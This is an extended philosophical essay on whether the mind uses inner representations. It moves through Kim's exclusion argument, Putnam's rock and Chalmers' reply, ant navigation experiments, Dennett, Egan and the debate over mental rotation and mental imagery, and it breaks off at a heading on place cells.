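Devitt finds this too easy, since anyone could protect a doubtful theory by saying that it applies "at a different level". He accepts such a defence only if the higher-level theory explains something that the lower-level one does not, and the lower-level facts bring about the higher-level ones. He thinks Fodor's theory fails on both counts. The second failure seems especially clear. A structure's syntax depends only on its relations to other structures in the same system, whereas what it refers to depends partly on the world outside, so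 the form of Sam's thought does not determine that it is about Sam.

Devitt concludes that psychologists should keep content in their laws and give up the claim that syntax implements it. Content is worth keeping because a syntactic theory could predict every movement of the rat's legs but would not explain why the rat finds food on most days and misses it the day after the experimenter moves the box. The rat succeeds when its expectation is true, so anyone who wants to explain its success and failure, as well as its movements, has to say what the expectation is about.

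### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim had a more general objection to anyone who accepts token physicalism but rejects type physicalism. Applied to the rat, it goes as follows:

1. The rat's expectation causes its muscles to contract.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some physical property of the rat's brain is enough to make the muscles contract.
3. If expectations have many possible realisations, expecting food is not the same property as that physical property.
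4. Muscle contractions do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, like a man whom two bullets hit at once.
5. So the physical property does all the work, and the expectation causes nothing.

Token physicalism does not avoid this conclusion. On this view the expectation and the brain event are a single event, but one can still ask which of its properties produced its effects. Fred Dretske's example was a soprano who sings a word and shatters a glass. The sound has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness, and would have broken even if the word had meant something else.

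Many philosophers think the argument must be wrong because it rules out too many causes. If it rules out expectations, it seems to rule out valve lifters as well, since the shape and rotation of the camshaft are enough to open the valves. Kim accepted something close to this. In his view, to be a valve lifter is just to have some property that lifts valves, and in this engine that property is the camshaft's shape. Likewise, the causal powers of the rat's expectation are those of whatever brain state realises it in the rat. This lets the expectation remain a cause, but it again divides psychology into separate theories for different kinds of brain.

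Stephen Yablo gives a more ambitious reply, using the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its redness was irrelevant. She would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so "red" identifies the cause better than "scarlet" does. Similarly, if the rat would still have run left had slightly different neurons carried its expectation, the expectation is a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern of firing.

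Karen Bennett questioned the fourth step. Two bullets are separate causes because either could have hit without the other, but the rat could not have been in that exact brain state, with the same history and surroundings, without expecting food. There is therefore no coincidence to explain.

Kim could answer that the firing still moves the muscle. He seems to use "cause" to mean what produces the movement, while Yablo seems to mean the fact that made the difference to whether it occurred. Experimenters mostly study causes in Yablo's sense, because they change one condition and observe whether the result changes. In that sense, inner states can be causes without being reducible. Even if Kim is right, his argument doesn't support strict behaviourism, because the brain state that alone produces the movement is also an inner state.

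Content needs a further defence because it depends on things outside the head. Dretske suggested that content explains how the brain came to be arranged as it is. Because a certain state of the rat's brain occurred during training when food was on the left, learning connected that state to left turns. What the state indicated then helps explain why the state can now move the rat's muscles, although what it indicated does not itself move them.

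### Does a rock expect food?

All these arguments take for granted that there is a fact about which functional states a physical system has. Putnam, who had done more than anyone to make functional descriptions of the mind popular in the 1960s, challenged this in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. His example was a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. A rock will do for the object:

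1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light, heat and the pull of other bodies keep changing it slightly.
2. Let r₁ be the set of exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₇. No two of these sets overlap.
3. Define "state A" of the rock as "in r₁, r₃, r₅ or r₇" and "state B" as "in r₂, r₄ or r₆".
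4. The rock is then in A for the first minute, in B for the second, in A for the third, and so on.
5. Given the rock's surroundings, the laws of physics take it from each of these states to the next, so its being in A brings it about that it is later in B.
6. The rock therefore goes through the machine's states in the right order because of physical laws, and so it implements the machine.

For a more complicated machine, one only has to group the minutes differently. The third step works by counting an arbitrary list of physical states as a single functional state. Fodor had allowed this when he argued that the physical states that realize a psychological kind need have nothing in common except that they realize it.

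A rock does not write digits or run through mazes, so it cannot implement a machine that has to respond to inputs. But Putnam argued that if a system has the right inputs and outputs, one can assign to it any inner states that would connect them. A claim about functional states would then imply nothing beyond a claim about behaviour, and functionalism would become a form of behaviourism. The physicalist constraint, as Fodor understood it in 1965, would not exclude any theory that predicted the behaviour correctly, because the nervous system would have the states that each such theory described.

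David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam had described only what the rock actually did. A machine's table also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. Whenever the machine is in A, however it got there, it goes to B, and an implementation has to satisfy conditionals like this one too. If a cloud had passed over and cooled the rock slightly in the third minute, the rock might have been in a state outside all seven sets, and nothing in Putnam's construction would have made it go on to B.

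Chalmers then showed that this reply is not enough on its own. Suppose an object contains something that works as a clock, never returning to an earlier reading, and something that works as a dial, staying wherever it is set. Because no combination of reading and dial position ever recurs, the combinations can always be assigned to the machine's states so that all the conditionals are true. Many ordinary objects contain a clock and a dial in this sense.

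His solution was to consider machines whose states have parts. A computer with 100 memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. To implement it, an object needs a separate part for each cell, and each part must change as the program specifies, whatever states the others are in. There is no reason to think a rock meets this condition. So the constraint excludes something only when a theory says what the parts of a state are and how they interact. The claim that a child is in "state 1" is almost impossible to refute by examining her brain. It is much easier to test the claim that she keeps the carry apart from the digits and uses it when she adds the next column, because researchers can look for something that changes with the carry alone. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem, since they can choose how to match a network's activity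 with the states of a proposed algorithm.

### From behaviour back to the brain

Fodor used the constraint to argue that findings in neuroscience could refute psychological theories. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam King used it to test theories of the brain against behaviour. If behaviour proves that an animal stores certain quantities, then its brain must have a mechanism that stores them, and a theory of the brain that includes no such mechanism is wrong.

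One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders far from its nest for food and then runs almost straight home. If someone picks it up at the food and puts it down elsewhere, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the food, and then searches for the nest there. It must therefore keep a running total of its movements, as the blind rats in the sunburst maze may have done. To update the total at each step, the ant needs something that holds the old value until it can add the new movement.

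Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested this in 2006 by changing ants' legs. After the ants had walked 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, the experimenters glued stilts of pig bristle to some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, and the ants with short legs went less than 6. Apparently the ants had stored something like a number of steps. The stored state also meets the other conditions for a representation, because it stands for a distance, guides the ant, and is wrong when the ant's stride has changed.

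Gallistel and King thought that the usual theory of memory could not explain how animals remember distances and durations. Most neuroscientists believe that animals learn by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. But the strength of a synapse can depend on how often two neurons have fired together, how closely in time and how recently. Many different histories could produce the same strength, so the brain could not recover a distance or a duration from it. Gallistel and King concluded that the brain needs a memory it can write to and read from, like a computer's, and suspected that this memory consists of molecules inside neurons.

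The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. The ants do store a distance, but one ambiguous synapse does not prove that many synapses together cannot hold a number, just as a word can be clear even if one of its letters is ambiguous. A brain can also hold a quantity temporarily in continuing neural activity. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a ring of neurons in the fruit fly with one active region that moves around the ring as the fly turns, tracking its heading even in the dark. Thomas Stone and colleagues (2017) built a model from the anatomy of the bee's brain in which continuing activity adds up the bee's movements and then steers it home.

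In 2022 Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues cooled ants until they stopped moving, which should also have interrupted most of their brain activity. After warming up, the ants still set off in the right direction but no longer ran the right distance. The memory for direction, at least, seems to have some basis more durable than ongoing brain activity.

The best evidence for storage inside a single neuron comes from Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014). In ferrets, they electrically stimulated the fibres that lead to a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, and stimulated a second input a fixed fraction of a second later. After training, stimulating the first fibres alone made the cell pause its firing, and the timing of the pause matched the interval. Since the experimenters controlled the input directly, the cell itself seems to have learned the duration. The experiment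 did not identify the molecules responsible, or show that other neurons can read the stored value and calculate with it, as the ant must.

Changes in synapses are clearly important for some memories. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues (2014) trained rats to fear stimulation of a brain pathway by pairing it with a shock. When they weakened the synapses in that pathway, the fear disappeared, and when they strengthened them again, it returned. Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) trained mice and then gave them a drug that prevented the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice no longer showed fear in the place where they had received a shock, but they froze when the experimenters used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training. Some of the memory had survived without the usual strengthening, perhaps in which neurons were connected rather than in how strongly.

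Synaptic strength was always most plausible as the basis for memories such as a link between a place and a shock, but the ant has to remember how far it has walked. Gallistel and King were right that neuroscientists need to explain how a brain stores such a value and adds to it. Evidence from flies and bees suggests that ordinary circuits can do part of this, so the behaviour does not yet require us to conclude that the memory is stored in molecules.

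## What explanatory success entitles a scientist to believe

Gallistel and King believed in a memory mechanism that nobody had found, because they saw no other way to explain what ants do. Psychologists often argue like this. For example, a psychologist might conclude that rats have expectations because the theory that they expect food predicts their behaviour well. Whether that follows depends partly on what she means by "expectation".

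### Habit strength read two ways

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, complained that psychologists did not distinguish between two kinds of theoretical term. One of their examples was Clark Hull's "habit strength", H, which Hull calculated from four things that an experimenter can measure:

H = M · (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

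Here w is the amount of reward, t is the delay before it, t′ is the time between stimulus and response, and N is the number of rewards so far. The other letters are constants. The last bracket describes how a habit grows with practice. If i is 0.1, for example, the bracket equals 0.63 after ten rewards and 0.86 after twenty.

On one reading, "habit strength" is only a name for the right-hand side of this equation. MacCorquodale and Meehl called such a term an intervening variable. The question of whether habit strength exists is then just the question of whether rats respond as the equation implies. If they do, anyone who accepts the data must accept habit strength, and the only other question is whether the name is convenient. Hull could have grouped the terms differently and named other quantities. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent sets of variables, and none is truer than the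 others.

On the other reading, habit strength is a condition that rewards build up in the rat's nervous system. The term is then a hypothetical construct, and rats might lack any such condition even if they all obey the equation. MacCorquodale and Meehl compared this to the physics of gases. If a gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics, then pressure times volume must be constant at a given temperature. But that law about pressure and volume does not imply that gases consist of such particles.

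Only the second reading gives a physiologist something to look for. Hull moved between the two. He defined a unit of inhibition by how much it reduces responding, which makes inhibition an intervening variable. He then explained why inhibition fades by supposing that the blood carries away an inhibitory substance. If there is no such substance, the explanation is wrong, though the unit is still usable. Skinner avoided this risk by assuming nothing about inner events, so MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that no discovery about them could disturb him. But for the same reason, no such discovery could favour his laws over a rival set that predicted the same behaviour.

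Behaviour can still refute a claim about an intervening variable if the theorist ties the variable to several measures. Hull held that how quickly a rat responds, how likely it is to respond and how long it keeps responding without reward all depend on a single "reaction potential". The three measures should therefore rise and fall together exactly, apart from random fluctuations and measurement errors, but in 1948 nobody knew whether they did.

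MacCorquodale and Meehl also criticised psychoanalysts for introducing a term as one kind and then using it as the other. "Libido" begins as a general name for sexual needs but is soon described as something that flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. They objected because the nervous system has no pipes for such a fluid, not because libido is unobservable. They asked that a hypothetical construct fit what the next lower science already knows, which is a version of the physicalist constraint. Their rejection of libido is provisional, since they admitted that some undiscovered neural process might sufficiently resemble a dammed-up fluid.

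### Inference to the best explanation

A psychologist who means "expectation" as a hypothetical construct needs an argument that goes beyond her data. Realists usually infer that the state exists because it best explains the behaviour. For Adams and Dickinson's rats, they would argue that the best explanation of the drop in pressing is that the rats had learned which food pressing brings, so the rats probably have an inner state that links pressing with that food.

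*Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) describes the standard realist view as a general rule that scientists are committed to representations if and only if their best-supported theories use them to explain something.

Simplicity is a weak reason to believe in such a state, since a psychologist can accept the simpler account and still treat its terms as summaries, as Skinner could with "thirst". Successful new predictions are better evidence. One example is the prediction that a rat will also press less after eating its fill of the food, which a formula fitted to the illness experiments does not imply. When a hypothesis correctly predicts a kind of result that nobody used in forming it, its success is less likely to be luck. A theory that covers many different kinds of result gains support in a similar way.

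Even when a hypothesis predicts behaviour better than any known rival, its success supports only the part that produced the prediction. If the hypothesis correctly predicts when a rat will press a lever for food pellets, we can conclude that something in the rat links pressing with pellets, but not what form it takes. Scientists also cannot be sure that no other hypothesis would do as well, since they can only compare the explanations that someone has thought of.

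The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects to all such inferences, arguing that scientists can use a successful theory and remain agnostic about the unobservable things in it. The position is consistent, but it gives behaviourists no special support. According to Drayson, philosophers like van Fraassen count only unaided perception as observation, so they deny that anyone observes cells through a microscope. A psychologist who rejects expectations for this reason should be equally cautious about neurons.

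### Patterns and fictions

Daniel Dennett thinks we can be justified in attributing beliefs without inferring anything about structures in the brain. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Transmitting it by listing the colour of every dot always takes 900 bits. If each of the ten rows alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a much shorter message will do. If random errors then change nine of the dots, the sender has to add their positions, at ten bits each, but the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

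He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can assume that he sees it coming and wants to avoid it, and so predict that he will duck. Nobody could make this prediction by tracing every nerve impulse.

Dennett's more elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough grid, with perhaps ten trillion cells, could contain a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of every cell through many thousands of steps. She could also treat it as a chess player, work out the best move, and predict that it will make that move. This would take far less work, but she would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

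Fodor thought that if beliefs predict behaviour so well, there must be matching structures in the brain. Dennett replied that the regularity in behaviour could result from many small processes, none of which corresponds to a belief. Evolution and learning can also produce a system that conforms to a good rule without containing the rule, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

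This justifies more than a convenient way of talking, because a description that fits nothing would not shorten the list. Most realists want more than this, though, because for an hour Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table, fits the pattern of an intelligent speaker as well as a person does. Dennett also allows that two people can benefit from different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and one complicated with few, and neither need be wrong.

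*Really Real Patterns* (2022) says it is unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves, and proposes a stricter criterion. A system clearly has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the system has it. This should exclude Putnam's rock, which implements a complicated machine only if the interpretation is a long, arbitrary list of physical states.

Fictionalists talk about representations without believing in them. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, compares this to scientists who describe subatomic particles as tiny planets. Mark Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) explores the view, which seems to let neuroscientists keep a useful way of talking without having to explain how a brain state comes to be about anything. Sprevak doubted that it avoids that problem. He also objected that fictional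 representations cannot provide the explanations that cognitive science requires. For example, a map that exists only in a fiction cannot guide the rat's movements.

*Predictive processing and the representation wars* sketches a reply, which is that scientists may need to talk about representations to understand the brain even if there are none. That is possible, but a fictionalist still has to explain what about the brain makes talking about representations so useful.

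In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon extends fictionalism to everyday talk of the mind as an inner world of representations. Critics object that the view undermines itself, because a fictionalist explains it in terms of imagination or make-believe, which are also mental states. Toon tries to answer them. Someone who is a fictionalist only about neuroscience can avoid the problem by accepting that people really do imagine things.

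### Believing in what one can manipulate

All these views concern how well talk of representations explains or predicts. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a different basis for belief. Physicists spray electrons onto a cold ball of niobium to change its charge, and Hacking thought that if they can spray electrons, then electrons are real. On his view, an experimenter who uses electrons as tools can believe in them without believing any particular theory about them.

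Nanay's *Entity Realism About Mental Representations* (2019) applies this idea to psychology. Nanay thinks we have good reason to believe in a representation if changes in it directly influence behaviour and if non-representational processing of the sensory input does not readily explain the result. The second condition excludes sunflower buds, which follow the sun by a mechanism that botanists understand well. He grants that a simpler or more powerful explanation would also be a reason to posit representations, but thinks it is a much weaker one.

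One of Nanay's examples is an experiment by McIntosh and Lashley with two familiar British brands of matches, one of which comes in a box 25% larger than the other. When people reached for a copy of the smaller brand's box, enlarged to the size of the other, they opened their hands less widely than they did for the real larger box. Their grip therefore depended on the brand as well as on the size they saw. Hull might have said that the colours on the box had come to evoke a certain grip, and Nanay concedes that some explanation like this might work.

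Nanay therefore adds an everyday case. You look at a cup and close your eyes, and a friend tells you she has moved it 10 centimetres to the left. You can still pick it up fairly well. To do so, you have to combine the cup's remembered position relative to your body with information you received in words. He sees no way to explain this without representations.

This seems a good argument for representations, but it still relies on inference to the best explanation. Drayson points out that the experimenters changed objects, not inner states. They inferred that an inner state had changed because this best explained how people reached. The same is true of the friend who moves the cup.

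Drayson finds a closer parallel to spraying electrons in work by Salzman and colleagues (1990), who electrically stimulated neurons that respond to motion in a certain direction. The stimulation made monkeys more likely to move their eyes in that direction. Thomson and Piccinini cite this experiment in *Neural Representations Observed*, where they argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations. *Neural Representations Unobserved* denies that anyone has yet observed map-like representations in neural activity.

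The stimulation is strong evidence that the neurons affect what the monkey does. It doesn't show whether their activity represents motion, because that depends on what makes something a representation. So scientists can justify believing in a state by manipulating it, with much less theory than Nanay's critics might expect, but they still need a theory of what the state is about.

### Egan's gloss

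In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), Frances Egan accepts that the internal states are real but gives a different account of what they are about. Her example is a machine that adds. One mapping, the realisation function, groups the machine's physical states into vehicles according to what they cause. Another, the interpretation function, assigns numbers to the vehicles. If the machine is in the states we interpret as 2 and 3, it goes into the state we interpret as 5. She thinks such vehicles are as real as genes, which biologists also identify by what they do, leaving out much of the chemistry.

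She thinks content is a "gloss", an informal description that scientists add. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarises her 2025 book in three claims:

- No special relation has to connect a state with what it represents.
- The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- Scientists always attribute content for some practical purpose.

Egan thinks the theory itself consists of the mathematical function that a system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and facts about which external conditions normally accompany which internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why a frog usually catches its food. Someone who studies the frog's place in its pond may say that a state in its brain represents a fly, while someone who studies how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan differs from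 fictionalists in believing that the state exists and helps to move the tongue, and from Dennett in requiring a particular structure inside the animal.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists cannot find the vehicles without relying on content. Researchers look for a signal that varies with something in the experiment, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally assume that the signal represents it. They may then decide that the timing of the spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content belongs to the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to become a realist about content or give up her realism about vehicles.

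In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that a stimulus feature helps to determine content but is not itself content. Her theory already includes the relation between the feature and the vehicle. Researchers can also use a provisional content to find a vehicle, then replace that content with a better description. She seems right that how scientists discover a structure does not settle what is essential to it. Her view would face a more serious problem if different assumptions about content led researchers to pick out different vehicles and nothing in the brain favoured either choice.

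Orlandi makes a different criticism, that although we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that the answer depends on our interests. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she argues that the same state could have had another content. Suppose that cells in the auditory system compute the same function as cells in the visual system. If a state's purpose partly determines what kind of state it is, these cells are not in the same kind of state.

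Orlandi adds that a realist can explain why the mapping from the mathematics to the brain works so well by saying that the brain really computes with states that have content. Egan's account suggests a reply, which is that causes inside the system explain how it gets from one state to the next, and its normal correlations with the world explain why the result is useful. This explains the frog's success without mentioning content. But to call its snap at a pellet a mistake, someone must decide what the state was supposed to track. Egan thinks this choice depends on the scientist's purposes, while Orlandi thinks the mechanism, the animal and its environment limit it.

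In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's conditions for including content in a theory and argues that some contents meet them. The example comes from Chang and Tsao (2017), who studied face cells in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell in effect multiplied these numbers by its own 50 weights and added the results. Cells in one region mostly responded to shape and those in another mostly to appearance, but both kinds performed the same calculation. Heemskerk concludes that scientists have to distinguish the two kinds by content.

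Egan could reply that they differ in what they correlate with, and that her theory already includes such facts. Heemskerk therefore also requires that later parts of the brain be able to decode a state's content from it, which correlation alone does not guarantee. This would make content depend less on the scientist's purposes and more on how the brain works. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same way.

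### A cell that responds to edges

Some cells in the primary visual cortex fire when a border between dark and light crosses their part of the visual field. Neuroscientists often say that such a cell represents an edge. If the brightness at six neighbouring points is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the cell responds to the jump of 40 between the third and fourth points. The edge of a table could produce this jump, and so could the edge of a shadow. If the cell represents the edge of an object, its response to the shadow is an error, but if it represents a sudden change in brightness, its response is correct in both cases.

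| Position | What it implies about the cell | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening variable | "Edge signal" only summarises how light affects what the animal does. | The animal's behaviour does not fit the summary. |
| Inference to the best explanation | The firing really represents an edge and can be wrong about it. | A theory without content explains the animal's successes and mistakes equally well. |
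| Dennett | The animal sees an edge if this assumption predicts what it does, whether or not any one cell matches the edge. | The assumption has so many exceptions that it saves no work. |
| Fictionalism | The cell represents nothing, but it is useful to talk as if it did. | The best explanation of the animal's behaviour works only if the content is real. |
| Nanay | The representation exists if changing it directly changes behaviour and simple processing of the light cannot explain the change. | Changing the firing has no effect on behaviour, or simple processing explains the effect. |
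| Egan | The cell, or a structure it belongs to, really has this role in a computation, and "edge" is a gloss. | No such structure exists, or the facts about the animal settle the content whatever scientists want to explain. |

The entry for Nanay extends his argument, which he makes in detail only for representations that guide action. He does think that the primary visual cortex can misrepresent and the retina cannot. Fictionalism is the hardest of these positions to test, because a fictionalist can accept any result about the cell and still call talk of edges a useful story.

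Suppose experimenters silence the cell and the animal behaves exactly as before. If other cells have not taken over its work, the result counts against Nanay's criterion and against any claim by a realist or by Egan that this cell guides the animal. Dennett could accept the result, since he never required a cell to match the edge. If the animal instead starts to bump into tables, the cell matters, but the experiment does not show whether the cell represented edges or changes in brightness, because silencing it would have removed either signal.

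## Whether evidence can single out one representation in a brain

In the 1970s psychologists tried to find out from people's behaviour what a mental image is. They agreed that people can imagine a mug turning round, but disagreed about whether the brain state behind this experience works like a picture of the mug or like a description, such as "the handle is on the left".

### Mental rotation

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, turned by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could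 while keeping mistakes to a minimum.

The participants were right 96.8% of the time. When the objects were the same, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, depending on the person. The average slope corresponds to roughly 60 degrees per second. All the participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could do this only up to a certain speed.

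Some objects had turned in the plane of the page, like a crooked painting on a wall, and others in depth, like someone on a swivel chair. A turn in the plane leaves the shape of a drawing unchanged, whereas a turn in depth changes the lengths and angles of its lines. Turns in depth took people no longer than turns in the plane, though we might expect them to if people had been turning a flat picture in their heads. The results fit an inner model of a solid object better than an inner photograph.

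According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, findings on mental rotation suggested that analog representations have an important role in thinking. An analog representation varies along with what it represents, as the hand of a clock moves with the time. The findings were awkward for cognitive scientists who thought of the mind as a digital computer.

### Pylyshyn's alternative

In *Mental imagery* (2002), Pylyshyn argues that when psychologists ask people to imagine something, they simulate what they would see if it were happening. People know that an object takes longer to turn further, so they take longer to imagine a larger turn. Their response times then reflect what they know about objects, and the experimenter learns little about how their brains represent them.

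Pylyshyn's comparison is a box that sends English words in Morse code. Two short pulses (i) usually come before a single short one (e), except after a certain longer sequence (c). An engineer could search the wiring for the reason and never find it, because the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c".

Pylyshyn proposed telling the two kinds of explanation apart by changing what people believe about the task. If their responses change in a way that fits the new belief, the original pattern probably came from their knowledge. He applied this test to an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, in which people memorised a map, focused on one place in their image of it, and pressed a button when they could "see" another. The further apart the places were, the longer they took. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon instead had people imagine a light going off at one place as another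 came on elsewhere, and distance no longer affected how long they took. Distance also had no effect when people had to give the compass direction from the second place to the first.

This explains the map results well, because participants decide for themselves when they "see" the second place. It is less convincing for the cube figures. Knowing how long a turn takes does not tell anyone whether two objects match, and people trying to answer quickly had no reason to add a delay. Something in them apparently had to do more work when the angle was larger. Pylyshyn himself doubts that imagery is the same as other reasoning, but he defends the idea as a starting assumption because he thinks nobody has yet said clearly how they differ.

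### Anderson's matching argument

People could go through a series of intermediate orientations without turning a mental picture. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could never settle whether they are turning one, because a representation yields no predictions until a theorist adds processes that use it.

Pylyshyn had made the same point about processes, but Anderson thought that both sides still gave it too little weight in their arguments. For example, Pylyshyn had objected to mental pictures because people forget meaningful parts of a scene, such as the light fixture in a dining room, whereas a damaged photograph loses an arbitrary patch. Anderson's model of picture memory avoids this objection by storing a scene as several small pictures, one for each meaningful part, linked by verbal labels. A person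 could then lose the picture of the light fixture and keep the others.

His general argument starts with a theory that has three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response:

response = D(T(E(S)))

Now take a different set of representations. Let f be a rule that pairs each old representation with exactly one new one and that can be computed in both directions, so that f⁻¹ leads from the new one back to the old. The rival theory has these processes:

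E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. If each step takes the same time in both, they also predict the same response times.

Anderson applied this to a version of the rotation task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the person represents the letter R as a grid of 1s and 0s that show which squares are filled. Each step turns the whole grid slightly, and when the letter is upright, the person compares it with a stored R. On the description theory, the person has a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's tilt. Each step reduces the tilt by a few degrees. Suppose a step covers 10 degrees and lasts a sixth of a second. A letter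 tilted by 120 degrees then takes 12 steps, or 2 seconds, on either theory.

Anderson argued that making the description change so slowly is no more arbitrary than making the grid turn slowly. The slow change may seem artificial because the person could replace 120 with 0 in one step. But a computer can also calculate a grid's final position directly, so pictures don't have to turn gradually either.

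### How far the argument reaches

The argument still allows evidence to rule out some theories. The rule f exists only if the rival keeps all the distinctions that the original makes. If people stored only the name of the letter, they could not tell an R from its mirror image. People can tell them apart, which refutes that theory and all its equivalents.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that such a rule generally connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can affect performance. For example, someone with a blurred mental picture of a street might confuse two houses that look alike, while someone with an incomplete description might confuse two houses with similar names. Checking which mistakes people make is a good way to test particular theories, but Anderson could still construct a description that loses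 exactly the details the blurred picture loses.

A more damaging reply is that the matching process may have to be very complicated. T\* translates the new representation back into the old one, carries out the old step and translates the result forward again. Suppose a code gives an arbitrary number to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. No simple arithmetic on these numbers corresponds to turning the grid. A brain that used this code would need an impossibly large lookup table, or would have to translate at every step and still finish as quickly as a brain that simply turned the grid. Anderson accepted that we can reject a rival representation as too complicated if it has no simpler process than this. But the list of lines has a simpler process, which only changes the tilt.

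Pylyshyn objected that psychologists do not treat theories as equal just because they predict the same response times. In one theory, the time might come from an equation, while in another it depends on the number of operations the mind performs. Psychologists would prefer the second. This is a reason to reject a theory on which people find the answer at once and then wait, but it does not help us choose between the grid and the list, because both take 12 steps.

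No one can count steps directly either. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, points out that a computational theory specifies operations but not how long they take, so response times are evidence for it only if the operations correspond to brain processes in a regular way. If the same operation were one kind of brain process on Monday and a much slower one on Tuesday, a longer response time would not indicate more operations. Buller concludes that each type of computational state must match a type of brain state. Psychologists may not need that much, because it would be enough if an operation took about the same time whenever a given person performed it. But they can check even this weaker assumption only by studying the brain.

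Anderson hoped that efficiency might narrow the choice a little. Programmers use lists for symbols and arrays for pictures because each makes certain calculations faster, and natural selection might have favoured separate codes for the same reason. He thought this could show that people have more than one kind of representation, but not which kinds. But brains are not always efficient. Buller cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of up to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference. They apparently searched to the end of the list even after finding the digit.

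Behaviour can show which distinctions people keep and, with some assumptions, how much work they do, but often not what form their representations take. Anderson thought that when two models go through exactly corresponding steps, the difference between them becomes almost meaningless. That is reasonable for a psychologist who only wants to predict responses, but less so for someone who wants to know what is in the brain, because the two models differ physically. One step of rotation changes squares all over the grid but only the tilt in the list. A suitable recording of the brain could show which change occurred. Anderson made an exception for "decisive physiological data", though he doubted anyone would obtain any.

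### A map on the cortex

Some of the physiological evidence in 1978 was too indirect to single out one kind of representation. Damage to the right half of the brain tends to impair performance on spatial tasks, and damage to the left half tends to impair performance on verbal ones. Supporters of mental pictures cited this as evidence for two kinds of code. Anderson answered that the two halves could store descriptions of different subjects, or carry out different operations on the same kind of description.

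Kosslyn later drew on more direct evidence from the visual cortex, parts of which contain retinotopic maps, where neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring patches of tissue. He proposed that people form mental images in a "visual buffer" with this kind of layout, and that other parts of the visual system then inspect them.

Slezak (2001), in *Representation*, replies that these maps are pictures "only for the theorist". A scientist can see that the active patch is shaped like a letter, but no one inside the head is looking at it. Kosslyn and colleagues had answered this objection by pointing out that they had written their theory as a computer program, which contains no inner observer. Slezak objects that one of their diagrams still has an unexplained box labelled "attention window".

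An inner observer is not necessary, because later cells could respond to the pattern on the map without seeing it. But Slezak is right that the layout proves little. If a surgeon could move every cell in the map to a random position without changing its connections, the map would no longer look like anything, yet the brain would work as before, apart from small delays along the longer fibres. The map's role depends on which cells receive its signals and what they do with them.

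### Place cells and grid cells

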